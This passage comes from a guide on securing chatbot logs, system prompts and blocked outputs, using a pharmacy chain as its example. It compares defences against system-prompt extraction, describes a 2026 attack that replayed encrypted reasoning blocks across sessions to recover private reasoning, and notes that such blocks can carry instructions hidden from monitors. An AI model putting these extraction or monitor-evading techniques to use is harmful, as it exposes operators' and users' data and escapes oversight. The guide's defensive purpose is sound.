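| Output filter | Removes the prompt's text from answers | 9–33% |
| Prompt obfuscation | Replaces the prompt with a version that has the same effect but means little to a reader | 1–14% |
| AdvGuard | Blocks suspicious messages | 1–9% |
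| PromptKeeper | Tests statistically whether an answer leaks the prompt and, if so, generates a new one from a dummy prompt | 0–3% |

The sandwich defense, which relies entirely on the model following instructions, did worst. PromptKeeper did slightly better than AdvGuard on this measure, but it requires the probability of the model producing each answer, which an operator renting a model may not be able to get. Obfuscation often requires access to the model's internals. AdvGuard requires only the customers' messages, so it is the easiest of the three to add to a rented model.

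GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the other target models are small, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current commercial models. Neither attack was designed to beat AdvGuard, and the researchers ran the released versions with default settings. An attacker who knew how AdvGuard worked could try to evade it by sending only a few short, varied messages.

The chain can test its own chatbot more fairly by showing the tester the suffix, explaining the overlap check, and giving her a day to get past both defences. If she succeeds only as often as someone who knows nothing about them, the defences probably don't depend on staying secret.

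### Publish the prompt or keep it secret

An operator could also give up on secrecy and publish the prompt.

Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024 to help developers and the public understand how the models work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses in chats with web search.

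Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found another gap in the published prompt when he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the prompt doesn't mention. The model described the tool's rules and attributed them to a separate block of instructions that Anthropic adds when certain features are on. A model can invent such an explanation, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. Willison had also noticed in April 2026 that the published text leaves out Claude's tool descriptions.

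xAI started publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after someone changed the prompt of its reply bot on X without authorisation, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The company's stated reason is that users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still lists the collection as public, but it may not match what Grok runs. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a sentence in its prompt, and Willison couldn't find that sentence in any published version. At the time, xAI updated the collection by hand.

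OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published the system prompts of their leading systems as of November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Withholding them may not achieve much, because *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, offers what it describes as the complete instructions for GPT-5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders can't easily confirm that they are accurate.

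The argument for secrecy is mostly commercial. Jawad and Brunel point out that people buy and sell good prompts on online marketplaces, and a company whose product is its prompt would give that product away by publishing it.

If an operator publishes its system prompt, there is no point in extracting the published text. Extraction can still reveal anything the operator left out, and outsiders can use it to check whether the published version is the one in use. But an attacker can study a published prompt for exceptions and loopholes without sending any suspicious messages that the operator might notice. Publishing the pharmacy's original prompt would have been a mistake because it contained an exception for self-declared nurses.

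The shortened prompt would be safe to publish, and customers might like to know that the chatbot has instructions to send dosing questions to a pharmacist. The chain doesn't have to publish its prompts, but it should write each one as though it will, and move or delete any sentence it wouldn't want on its website.

### Keep the prompt's text out of the log

None of these defences hides the system prompt from someone who can read the log. Even if a suffix defeats every attack through the chat window, the log still contains both the suffix and the system prompt.

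The chain can save each version of its system prompt once, in a separate store that few people can open, and give it an identifier such as "pharmacy-14". Each log record then contains the identifier instead of the full prompt. If the chain changes its prompt once a week, about 13 saved versions replace 3 million copies in the log over 90 days.

An identifier alone can mislead, because someone may edit version 14 without renumbering it. A hash reveals such an edit, because the chain's software calculates it from the exact text it sends to the model, and changing even one letter produces a different hash. If the hashes recorded for two strange answers match, a reviewer can tell that both came from the same prompt without reading it. Someone with access to the store can hash the saved version and check that it matches the hash in the record.

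An ordinary hash leaks a little information about the prompt, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Suppose an employee knew a whole prompt except for a discount code of two letters and two digits. There are only 67,600 such codes, and a laptop could try them all in less than a second. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key that reviewers don't have.

Prompts that include the date or the customer's name would produce a new hash for almost every request. Claude's published prompt, for example, has a placeholder for the current date and time. The software should hash the text before filling in the placeholders and record the values separately, treating names as personal data. Tool descriptions and the leaflets that the chatbot retrieves can have their own identifiers.

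The chain controls this only in logs that its own software writes. Bedrock's invocation log can still collect the whole request, so the chain would have to turn that log off or restrict access to it as tightly as access to the prompt store. If an answer reveals the prompt, the prompt's text also ends up back in the log, even when the overlap check blocks the answer.

Hiding the prompt text also makes errors harder for reviewers to trace. A reviewer who sees only the label "pharmacy-14" would have to ask someone with access to the full prompt whether one of its instructions caused a filter error.

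## Decide who may read which records

Operators and providers disagree about who should read blocked outputs, and each side is right about some of the records.

### Should operators see blocked text?

An operator that sees only a category name often can't tell whether the block was a mistake, or explain to a customer why the chatbot refused to help. Businesses in regulated industries have another reason to want the blocked text. TechRadar reports that many of them told Anthropic that the person who reviews flagged conversations "needs to be one of their own".

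Providers and security staff have good reasons to withhold blocked answers from operators. A dishonest operator could use them to get around the provider's filter, and even a well-meaning one may copy them into tickets and spreadsheets.

These arguments mostly concern different records. Hiding a wrongly blocked answer from a developer achieves nothing, since the customer should have received it. The developer needs to know how often the filter blocks instructions for misusing a medicine, but reading the dose wouldn't help her.

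Nobody can reliably tell the filter's mistakes from correctly blocked answers without reading them, so the pharmacy chain needs a small group of reviewers who read blocked answers first and release the mistakes to the developers.

When a provider's built-in filter blocks an answer, someone at the provider should read it first, because the operator may be the person the filter is meant to stop. An operator who suspects the block was a mistake reports it, and the provider releases the answer if the filter was wrong. This is slow, and it fails if the provider kept no copy of the answer. The operator could then send the provider the customer's question to run again, although the model may write a different answer.

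OpenAI has tried a different division with Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across several related requests. The operator receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives OpenAI's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later asks about remote access and the tools that detect it. Each question looks like research on its own, and the possible misuse appears only when a system compares them.

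This arrangement works for an operator looking for abusers among its own users. But if the operator is the abuser, only the operator can read the evidence. OpenAI can still suspend the account, but it would have to decide from a label unless the operator chose to share more.

These rules for an operator's staff follow from what each kind of content is useful for:

| Content | Why staff need it | What they may read |
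|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked answer | To fix the filter | Full text, once a reviewer has confirmed the error |
| Personal data | To answer that customer's complaint | Full text for the person handling the complaint, an excerpt without identifying details for developers |
| Offensive text | To judge whether the filter is too strict | An excerpt |
| Dangerous instructions | To count incidents and find repeat abusers | Category only, except for reviewers and investigators |
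| Suspected child sexual abuse images | To report them | Nothing, except for the people who handle reports |

An excerpt here means the sentence that triggered the filter and perhaps one on either side. An excerpt would have been enough to find the error in the French question about polite forms of address. It is a poor compromise for dangerous instructions, because the sentence that triggered the filter is probably the one that could hurt someone.

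### How Microsoft controls access to flagged content

Microsoft describes its review process for Azure OpenAI in enough detail for an operator to copy parts of it.

Software first scores prompts and answers for harm and looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to break the model's rules. Microsoft may then sample the flagged text for review, normally by an AI model. The monitoring system doesn't store the text that the model checks. Microsoft may have a person review the text when the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain.

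Microsoft sets these limits on human review:

- Only authorised employees can do it, and they can open only text that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern.
- They look up individual requests by ID.
- They work on secure access workstations, which are locked-down computers for sensitive tasks.
- A team manager approves access "just in time", meaning when an employee needs it and for a limited period.
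- Microsoft separates the stored text by customer and keeps it in the geographic area where the customer's service runs.
- For deployments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the employees are also there.

Together these limits apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person only the access the job requires. Microsoft recommends it to operators that manage their own Azure OpenAI service. A thief with a reviewer's password would still need the workstation and the manager's approval, and a curious employee couldn't easily search for a neighbour's name.

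Approval may be the weakest part of the process, because a manager with a backlog of cases has a reason to approve requests quickly. An operator that copies the process could have someone outside the review team approve access to its most harmful records.

Microsoft's old 30-day retention limit applied to all prompts and answers, according to its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft's current description gives no retention period and mentions a store of text for human review, which seems to cover less. An operator that needs a specific retention period should ask Microsoft for one in writing.

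Some customers can get an exemption, which Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. To qualify, a customer must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and Microsoft may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. Microsoft does not store an exempt customer's text for abuse monitoring or have people review it. The filters stay on unless the customer gets separate approval to turn them off.

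Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately when a customer is exempt from human review. Automated review can continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. An exempt customer accused of abuse would have to defend itself with its own logs.

An auditor can check the exemption in the Azure portal by opening the resource's "JSON view" and looking for a "ContentLogging" entry. The entry appears, with the value "false", only when storage for abuse monitoring is off. If it is missing, storage is on.

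Preview features need a separate check. Their terms allow authorised Microsoft employees to review flagged data unless the documentation for the feature says otherwise.

### Access at the pharmacy chain

The chain could replace its forty open accounts with these permissions:

| Role | Wrongly blocked answers | Personal data | Dangerous text | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full text | Excerpt without identifying details | Category only | Full text, if she maintains it |
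| Support agent | Excerpt | Full text for one complaint | Category only | Nothing |
| Safety reviewer | Full text | Full text of blocked records | Full text | Version identifier |
| Security investigator | Full text for one case | Full text for one case | Full text for one case | Full text for one case |
| Provider staff | Flagged text, under the provider's rules | Flagged text, under the provider's rules | Flagged text, under the provider's rules | Full text, if it is part of a flagged request |
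| Outside auditor | A sample | Excerpt without identifying details | Category only | Version identifier |

None of the chain's staff would have permanent access to the other 996,000 requests a month, where no filter blocked an answer. All forty can currently read those requests too, which contain far more personal data than the blocked ones.

Suppose a customer complains that the chatbot wouldn't tell her whether she could take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The support agent can open her conversation, but he sees only the category the filter gave the blocked answer, not its text. He passes the case to a reviewer, who reads the answer, decides the filter was wrong and releases the text to a developer. The agent can then tell the customer what happened.

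An investigation needs broader access for a short time. If a security investigator suspects that a customer account sent dozens of dangerous requests, she asks for that account's records and gives a case number and a reason. Someone outside her team approves access for, say, 48 hours, after which the system removes it automatically. The approval process should also allow emergency access on nights when no approver is available, as long as the system alerts a manager immediately.

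The system should log every view, search and export, with the person's name, the time and the case number. The log should identify the records without copying their text, or it becomes another store of dangerous answers. The people whose activity it records shouldn't be able to edit it, so that it is reliable in a later audit.

A company that runs chatbots for several pharmacies would also need to keep each pharmacy's records separate, as Microsoft does with its customers' records. Otherwise, an employee investigating one pharmacy's complaint could read another pharmacy's conversations.

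Records also need different deletion dates. The chain could set these:

| Record | Delete after |
|---|---|
| Dangerous text | 30 days |
| Other blocked text | 30 days, or when an open complaint closes |
| Confirmed filter errors, without personal data | One year |
| Filter categories and scores, without text | One year |
| Access log | Two years |

Confirmed errors are worth keeping as test material. The access log should be kept longest, since a leak may be discovered long after the chain has deleted the leaked text. These deletion dates have to apply to backups and monitoring tools as well as the main log.

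If the period is short, a customer who complains after six weeks will get a vaguer answer, and an investigator may miss a slow pattern of abuse.

### What providers keep, and who reads it

The chain can't set permissions for its provider's staff. Those depend on the provider's published rules and the contract.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts, answers and filter results. Some features store text separately and for longer. The conversations feature, for example, keeps messages until the operator deletes them.

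Approved customers can have their content left out of the abuse logs, but OpenAI can withdraw this exemption for particular models, after written notice, in two ways. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs that nobody reads unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

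Anthropic doesn't keep conversation content from its API by default, according to its *API and data retention*. The main exception is its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. It keeps prompts and answers from these for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2.

For these models, Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default. A flag from an automated system can lead to human review, but only by a small set of approved reviewers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that a tamper-proof log records every time a reviewer opens a conversation.

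The 30-day figure may mislead an operator that is mainly worried about blocked outputs. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even for a customer with a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic can keep the safety scores for up to seven years. Filter blocks and these flags may not always coincide, but a blocked output is surely more likely than an ordinary answer to be kept for more than 30 days.

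In 2025, Google's usage policies for its Gemini API set a retention period of 55 days and allowed authorised employees to assess flagged content. Operators should check whether both terms still apply.

| Provider | Normal retention | Flagged content | Who may read it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI needs it to prevent harm | OpenAI staff, unless the customer has an exemption | November 2026 |
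| Anthropic API | None by default, at least 30 days for Covered Models | Up to 2 years | For Covered Models, a few approved reviewers | November 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI | No period given | No period given | Authorised employees, with a manager's approval | May 2026 |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | | Authorised employees | 2025 |

Who can read the records also depends on the cloud service through which an operator rents a model. If the pharmacy chain used Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, the stored conversations would stay with AWS, and the chain would have to allow review by choosing the "aws_review" setting. AWS says most models on Bedrock don't currently require human review.

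According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company also plans to keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, and eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention until that system is ready. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The customer therefore has to provide the reviewers. A bank may already have them, but at a small operator the alerts might go unread.

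Promises about staff access cover only part of the risk. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that a company's software must still read the text to scan it, even if its employees can't, and that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since released a technical paper that helps outsiders understand its system's design, but the paper isn't an audit.

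### Laws that pull in different directions

Some laws require companies to keep records, while others require them to delete records or restrict access to them.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties haven't started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

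A chatbot that answers questions about a shop's products probably isn't high-risk, though one that recommended treatment might count as a medical device.

But Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and it lets a company keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Article 9 adds stricter conditions for health data, which would cover many questions to a pharmacy. Giving forty people access to every conversation for 90 days would be hard to justify under these rules.

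An operator can usually satisfy both laws, because the AI Act requires a record of events but generally not the full conversation. The chain could keep the time, model version, filter category and outcome for six months or longer, and delete the text after 30 days. In a few cases it will need to keep the text longer, and it should write down the reason for each.

US law on child sexual abuse material imposes both kinds of duty. *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (GovInfo, 2022), the relevant chapter of the federal criminal code, sets out reporting duties in section 2258A and limits on liability in section 2258B.

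Section 2258A requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. They must preserve the contents of the report for a year, a period Congress extended from 90 days in 2024. Section 2258B requires them to minimise the number of employees with access to the images and to permanently destroy the images if a law enforcement agency asks, according to the copy published by Civic Source, an unofficial collection of US laws.

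Because of these duties, OpenAI keeps images for manual review when its systems flag them as possible child abuse material, even for customers with zero data retention.

If the pharmacy's chatbot accepts photographs of prescriptions, someone could upload an illegal image. A reviewer who sees one should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and tell one of two named people who handle such reports. That person should preserve the material in a separate store exempt from the 30-day deletion. The chain should ask a lawyer beforehand whether the reporting duty applies to it directly, since the statute's definition of a provider covers communication and storage services but may not include every company with a chatbot.

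Courts can also override a deletion date. In the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

### Count the readers and records

One way to measure the effect of new permissions is to count record-and-reader pairs, where each pair is one dangerous record and one person who can open it. For the pharmacy chain's current logs, the count is:

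200 records × 3 months × 40 people = 24,000 pairs

With three reviewers and one month's retention, the figure is much lower:

200 records × 1 month × 3 people = 600 pairs

That is a 97.5 percent reduction, and most of it comes from removing readers. Cutting only the number of readers would leave the chain with 1,800 pairs, compared with 8,000 if it cut only the retention period.

The chain could go further by assigning each record to one reviewer and hiding it from the others. That would leave 200 pairs, or slightly more because reviewers would sometimes share a record to get a second opinion. The chain could then use five reviewers, each working one day a week, without adding any pairs. With only three, some would have to read dangerous text two days a week.

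The count gives equal weight to a vague threat and a precise method of poisoning someone, so the chain should also count its most harmful records separately. The count also leaves out the 3,800 other blocked outputs each month and the personal data in them.

The number of people who could open a record doesn't measure how many do or how likely each person is to misuse it. A single dishonest reviewer can still copy everything she has access to, so cutting the number of readers from 40 to three probably doesn't reduce the risk of a leak by the same proportion.

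The figure of 600 is also correct only if no one except the same three people can open any copy. If the chain restricts its log search tool but leaves the S3 files open to forty employees for 90 days, there are still 24,000 pairs. Administrators who manage permissions are also easy to miss, because they can often give themselves access without appearing on the list of reviewers.

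## Redact or encrypt what reviewers see

The pharmacy chain's three safety reviewers can open about 200 dangerous records a month. To decide whether the filter was right, they need the question and the answer, but usually not the customer's name and email address. The chain can redact those details before anyone reads the record, or encrypt the record so that nobody can read it without a key, but hiding more of the record limits what reviewers can judge.

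### What each method hides

Suppose a customer writes, "I'm Karin Holm, karin@example.com. How many of my husband Tomas's epilepsy tablets would make him sleep all day?" The model replies with a number, and the filter blocks the answer. The table shows what a reviewer would see if each method worked perfectly.

| Method | Question | Blocked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | I'm Karin Holm, [EMAIL_1]. How many of my husband Tomas's epilepsy tablets would make him sleep all day? | Unchanged |
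| Trained entity recognition | I'm [PERSON_1], [EMAIL_1]. How many of my husband [PERSON_2]'s epilepsy tablets would make him sleep all day? | Unchanged |
| Language model told to remove illnesses and doses too | I'm [PERSON_1], [EMAIL_1]. How many of my husband [PERSON_2]'s [ILLNESS_1] tablets would make him sleep all day? | Number removed |
| Summary | A customer asks how to sedate a relative with his own medicine. | The model gives a dose. |
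| Category | Dangerous advice, high severity | Nothing further |
| Encryption | Unreadable characters | Unreadable characters |

Pattern matching looks for text with a fixed shape, such as an email address or a card number. It's fast and predictable, but it can't find names, because they have no fixed shape. Software can still search for a name it already has. If Karin has logged in, the chain's server can remove "Karin" and "Holm" wherever they appear, and the reviewer loses almost nothing she needs. The server can't remove Tomas's name this way, because it doesn't have it on record.

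Trained entity recognition uses a small model that has learned from labelled examples to spot names and similar details from the words around them. It should find the name Tomas, but it also makes mistakes that pattern matching wouldn't, such as taking "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. If dates of birth are masked in a pharmacy's logs, the reviewer can no longer tell whether a dose was meant for a child. Replacing the date with an age band would solve that.

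A large language model can follow a plain-language instruction to remove illnesses, doses or a description that identifies someone without naming them. But it may reword the record while redacting it, or follow instructions that a customer planted in the text. If a provider runs the model, redaction also sends the record to one more place. It's safer to have the model list the exact words to remove and let ordinary code remove them, though any word the model copies wrongly then stays in the record. If the illness and dose are removed, even a pharmacist can't tell whether the blocked advice was dangerous.

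A model-written summary hides the original wording but may still include a name or a dangerous detail, and the reviewer has to trust that it is accurate. Showing only a category reveals no such details, but the reviewer can't tell from it when the filter was wrong, as it was with the French question about forms of address.

Only people with the key can read an encrypted record, and they can read all of it. Encryption therefore helps only if the key is kept separate from the log. Many cloud storage services encrypt files automatically and then decrypt them for every account with permission to read them, so the chain's forty employees would notice no difference. If a separate team controls the key, a reviewer can get access to one record for one case. Destroying the key also makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. However, nobody can search encrypted text for filter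 errors, and losing the key by accident destroys the evidence too.

### How well redaction tools work

A redaction tool's recall is the share of sensitive items it finds, so low recall leaves customers' sensitive data exposed. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are actually sensitive. When precision is low, the tool removes harmless words that the reviewer may need.

In recent tests, one tool found every personal detail in one dataset but only 2 percent of one kind of detail in another.

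In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on 100 invented résumés containing 900 personal details. One design, which searched for patterns and the résumé owner's known name, caught 800. The 100 it missed were all names of references, who are in the same position as Karin's husband. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with entity recognition, caught all 900 once the researchers added their own patterns for addresses, postcodes and dates of birth. Two cheaper designs that used a model only for names also caught all 900.

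These documents were easy, however, because all 100 had the same layout and the names came from short lists. The researchers checked whether 600 useful terms, such as skills and employers, survived, rather than measuring precision. All of them did, but only after the researchers had set the tools to ignore certain words, including "jack".

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a much harder test with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages, and ran five detectors on 1,000 records. They sorted the items by sensitivity. The top tier includes criminal offences, dates of birth and the special categories that Article 9 of the GDPR protects, such as health. Presidio found 7 percent of the items in this tier, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77 percent.

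Presidio also found only 2 percent of partial details, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, compared with 84 percent for Claude. Customers often give partial details like these, so a pharmacy's log probably contains many.

The sensitivity figures are approximate because people checking the labels disagreed more about the sensitivity tiers than about anything else. An average can also hide differences between categories. The OpenAI Privacy Filter, a free detector, found 57 percent of the most sensitive items, but many of those were account and ID numbers, and it had trouble with categories such as religion.

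A third test measured both recall and precision. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, compared their own detector with four others on SPY, a dataset that includes 100 medical consultations. SPY covers seven types of identifier, including names and phone numbers, but not illnesses.

| Tool | Dataset | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns plus known name | Invented résumés | 88.9% | Not reported |
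| Presidio with added patterns | Invented résumés | 100% | Not reported |
| Presidio | REDACT, most sensitive items | 7% | Not reported |
| GLiNER, a trained detector | REDACT, most sensitive items | 42% | Not reported |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | REDACT, most sensitive items | 57% | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | REDACT, most sensitive items | 74% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | REDACT, most sensitive items | 77% | Not reported |
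| OpenAI Privacy Filter | SPY, medical | 67.1% | 27.1% |
| gliner_multi_pii-v1, a version of GLiNER | SPY, medical | 31.4% | 48.3% |
| GLiNER2-PII | SPY, medical | 68.1% | 35.5% |

The SPY scores understate how much the tools hide, because the test counts only exact matches. If a tool masks "Tomas" and the right answer is "Tomas Holm", it gets both a miss and a false alarm, although it has hidden part of the name. Even so, these detectors miss a lot of personal information in medical text that their makers didn't write for them.

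A tool's score on its makers' own data is weak evidence of how well it would work on other data. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool that replaces personal details with stand-ins, and reports that no real details got through in 1,124 queries. In the same test, about half of what Presidio flagged as dates of birth were other dates. I wouldn't expect either result to hold for a pharmacy's log, which would contain misspellings and half-finished sentences.

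### Count the missed items

The chain can turn a recall figure into a number of exposed details:

exposed items = sensitive items × (1 − recall)

If each of the 4,000 blocked records a month contains two sensitive items, a tool with 95 percent recall misses 400 of the 8,000 items, and one with 99 percent recall misses 80.

| Recall | Exposed each month | Exposed in a log kept for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
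| 99% | 80 | 240 |
| 95% | 400 | 1,200 |
| 77% | 1,840 | 5,520 |

At 95 percent, if the misses fall at random, about 390 of the 4,000 records contain at least one exposed item. In practice, the misses will probably cluster by customer. A detector that doesn't recognise an unusual surname may miss it in every record, so a few customers could have their whole history exposed.

Running a second redaction tool over the first one's output can catch some of what the first missed, but both tools are likely to miss the same unusual names. If each tool has 95 percent recall, one alone would miss 400 of 8,000 items. Together they would miss 20 if their errors were unrelated, and somewhere between 20 and 400 if their errors overlapped.

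Low precision also causes problems. With GLiNER2-PII's scores on medical text, the chain would find about 5,450 of its 8,000 items and wrongly flag about 9,900 other pieces of text, more than two per record. Some of those would be names of medicines or companies. A reviewer who can't see which medicine an answer was about has to ask for the original record, which redaction was meant to keep from reviewers.

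The chain can accept some errors if it chooses carefully what to remove. I would remove names, contact details and account numbers but leave illnesses and medicines, because reviewers can't judge the advice without them. A missed name is then more serious, because the illness next to it is still readable. Even when the name is removed, a rare illness in a small town can identify someone.

### Dangerous text after redaction

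Karin's record shows a bigger limitation, which is that pattern matching and entity recognition can both work perfectly and still leave the blocked answer unchanged. Tools built for personal data look only for details about people. GLiNER2-PII's 42 labels include names, passwords and card numbers, but none covers a dose or a method of hurting someone.

Such a record is still at level 3 on the harm scale after redaction. It may become riskier, because a colleague who sees "redacted" on a file could reasonably assume it's safe to put in a ticket. The chain should use separate labels for "personal data removed" and "dangerous detail removed".

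Removing only the key detail from a dangerous answer may not hide it, though it lets the reviewer follow the rest. If the number of tablets is deleted from the answer to Karin's question, it may still appear in the model's reasoning or in a later message where the customer repeats it. Even if it's deleted everywhere, someone could make a fair guess from the maximum dose on the leaflet.

Redacted text can be easier to reconstruct than people expect, so removing it may not keep it secret. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that a trained model could produce a close version of another model's hidden reasoning from only the question and answer, with or without a short summary. The experiments covered maths, science and coding, so they don't show how well anyone could recover a deleted dose.

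The chain could test this by giving a pharmacist ten redacted answers and asking her to fill in the gaps. If she gets most of them right, the redaction protects only against readers who know less than she does. For dangerous text, showing only the answer's category is simpler and safer, and the three reviewers can open the original when they need it.

### Redact before the log or inside it

The chain can redact a record before any software stores it, or store the original and mask it when someone looks.

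Yashwant and colleagues place the redactor in front of the model, so the model, the provider, the logs and the monitoring tools all receive placeholders such as "[PERSON_1]". The placeholders are consistent, so a reader can still tell when two sentences are about the same person. At the pharmacy, this would also keep customers' details out of Bedrock's unmasked log, because those details would never reach Bedrock.

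Redaction adds little time. The fastest design that used a model took about 13 milliseconds per document, while a typical request to the language model took about nine seconds. Recovering redacted text is the bigger problem. If the chatbot has to use the customer's name in its answer, the chain must keep a list that matches placeholders to names, and that list needs as much protection as the unredacted log. A wrong redaction also can't be reversed without the list.

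Masking inside the log is reversible. Amazon CloudWatch's data protection feature, for example, finds sensitive details as log entries arrive and shows asterisks in their place when someone reads or searches the log. AWS supplies patterns for common types such as email addresses and card numbers, and operators can add their own, such as one for loyalty card numbers. The feature looks for identifiers, so a sentence about an illness stays readable.

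CloudWatch still stores the original value. Anyone whose account has a permission called "logs:Unmask" can see it, including administrators with full rights over the logs. Three other gaps matter at the pharmacy:

- Entries that arrived before the chain turned the feature on stay unmasked, so the old log would be exposed until its 90 days run out.
- The feature covers CloudWatch only, and Bedrock may be sending a second, unmasked copy to S3.
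- A dangerous answer contains no identifier, so nothing in it changes.

A tester can quickly check masking by searching the logs for the fake email address from the chain's marked test request. The tester should use an ordinary employee's account, because an administrator may see the original address and wrongly conclude that masking has failed.

### Encrypted reasoning

Some providers now encrypt their models' reasoning on a very large scale and give operators the encrypted text. In 2026, researchers found a serious weakness in how this encryption worked.

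Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, normally returned its full reasoning as readable text. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged some of the reasoning, Anthropic encrypted part or all of that block and returned it labeled "redacted_thinking", according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. The operator couldn't read the block but could send it back with the next request, and Anthropic would decrypt it so the model could continue from where it had stopped. A reviewer could also tell from the label that something had triggered the safety systems.

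Anthropic encrypts all of the reasoning from later models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the operator gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The newest models return an empty field by default, and no setting returns the original reasoning. Either way, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in its "signature" field. Reviewers can therefore no longer infer from encryption alone that anything was wrong.

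AWS says that Claude 4 models don't produce "redacted_thinking" blocks, and its *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists them only for Claude 3.7. But Anthropic's current page says that its API might still return them, so an operator's software should be able to handle them.

Anthropic gives operators an encrypted copy of the model's earlier reasoning because the model needs it to continue a conversation, and the operator's software sends the whole conversation back each time. An operator that logs full responses therefore stores all of the reasoning but cannot read, search or redact it.

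That carries a risk because blocks can work outside the original conversation. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tested services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted blocks from a different session, user or model. Someone with a copy of another person's block could use this to learn what was in it.

The providers' own systems decrypted a block whenever someone presented it, without checking whether it belonged to that person. Nobody had broken the encryption or stolen a key.

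To see how much this mattered, the researchers collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models. The sessions contained 315,320 encrypted blocks. Only 0.3 percent of the blocks contained private information, but 4.9 percent of the sessions had at least one such block. The finds included working notes with passwords and API keys. (The paper's totals for these items vary from one passage to another, so the share of sessions is easier to rely on.)

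In sessions from real users, 64 of the 704 private details that the researchers recovered appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. One cause was redaction. When a user asked an agent to clean up a session before publishing it, the model listed the sensitive details in its reasoning so that it could remove them, and the list stayed in the encrypted block.

The counts are uncertain because another AI model judged which blocks contained private information, and the researchers had no original text to compare with what they recovered. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than published sessions, because local sessions and live services are more likely to handle sensitive information.

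The researchers found harmful details in the reasoning behind a harmless answer, so a record that looks like level 0 could contain level 3 text in an encrypted reasoning block that nobody can inspect. An encrypted block from a stranger can also contain instructions that the model will follow and that no reviewer or monitoring tool can see.

Another researcher, Green, had reported the underlying weakness in May 2026 and said the providers didn't accept that it had security implications. After Panfilov and colleagues reported their own results to the providers, the same attacks stopped working.

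### Tie encrypted data to its user and conversation

Anthropic now checks where a block came from. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes two checks:

| Check | What has to match | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced the block | All accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
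| Account | The account that created the block, or one linked to it | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |

If the conversation doesn't match, Anthropic rejects the request unless the operator has chosen to have the block dropped. If the account doesn't match, Anthropic drops the block and continues with the request. It also limits which models can read one another's blocks.

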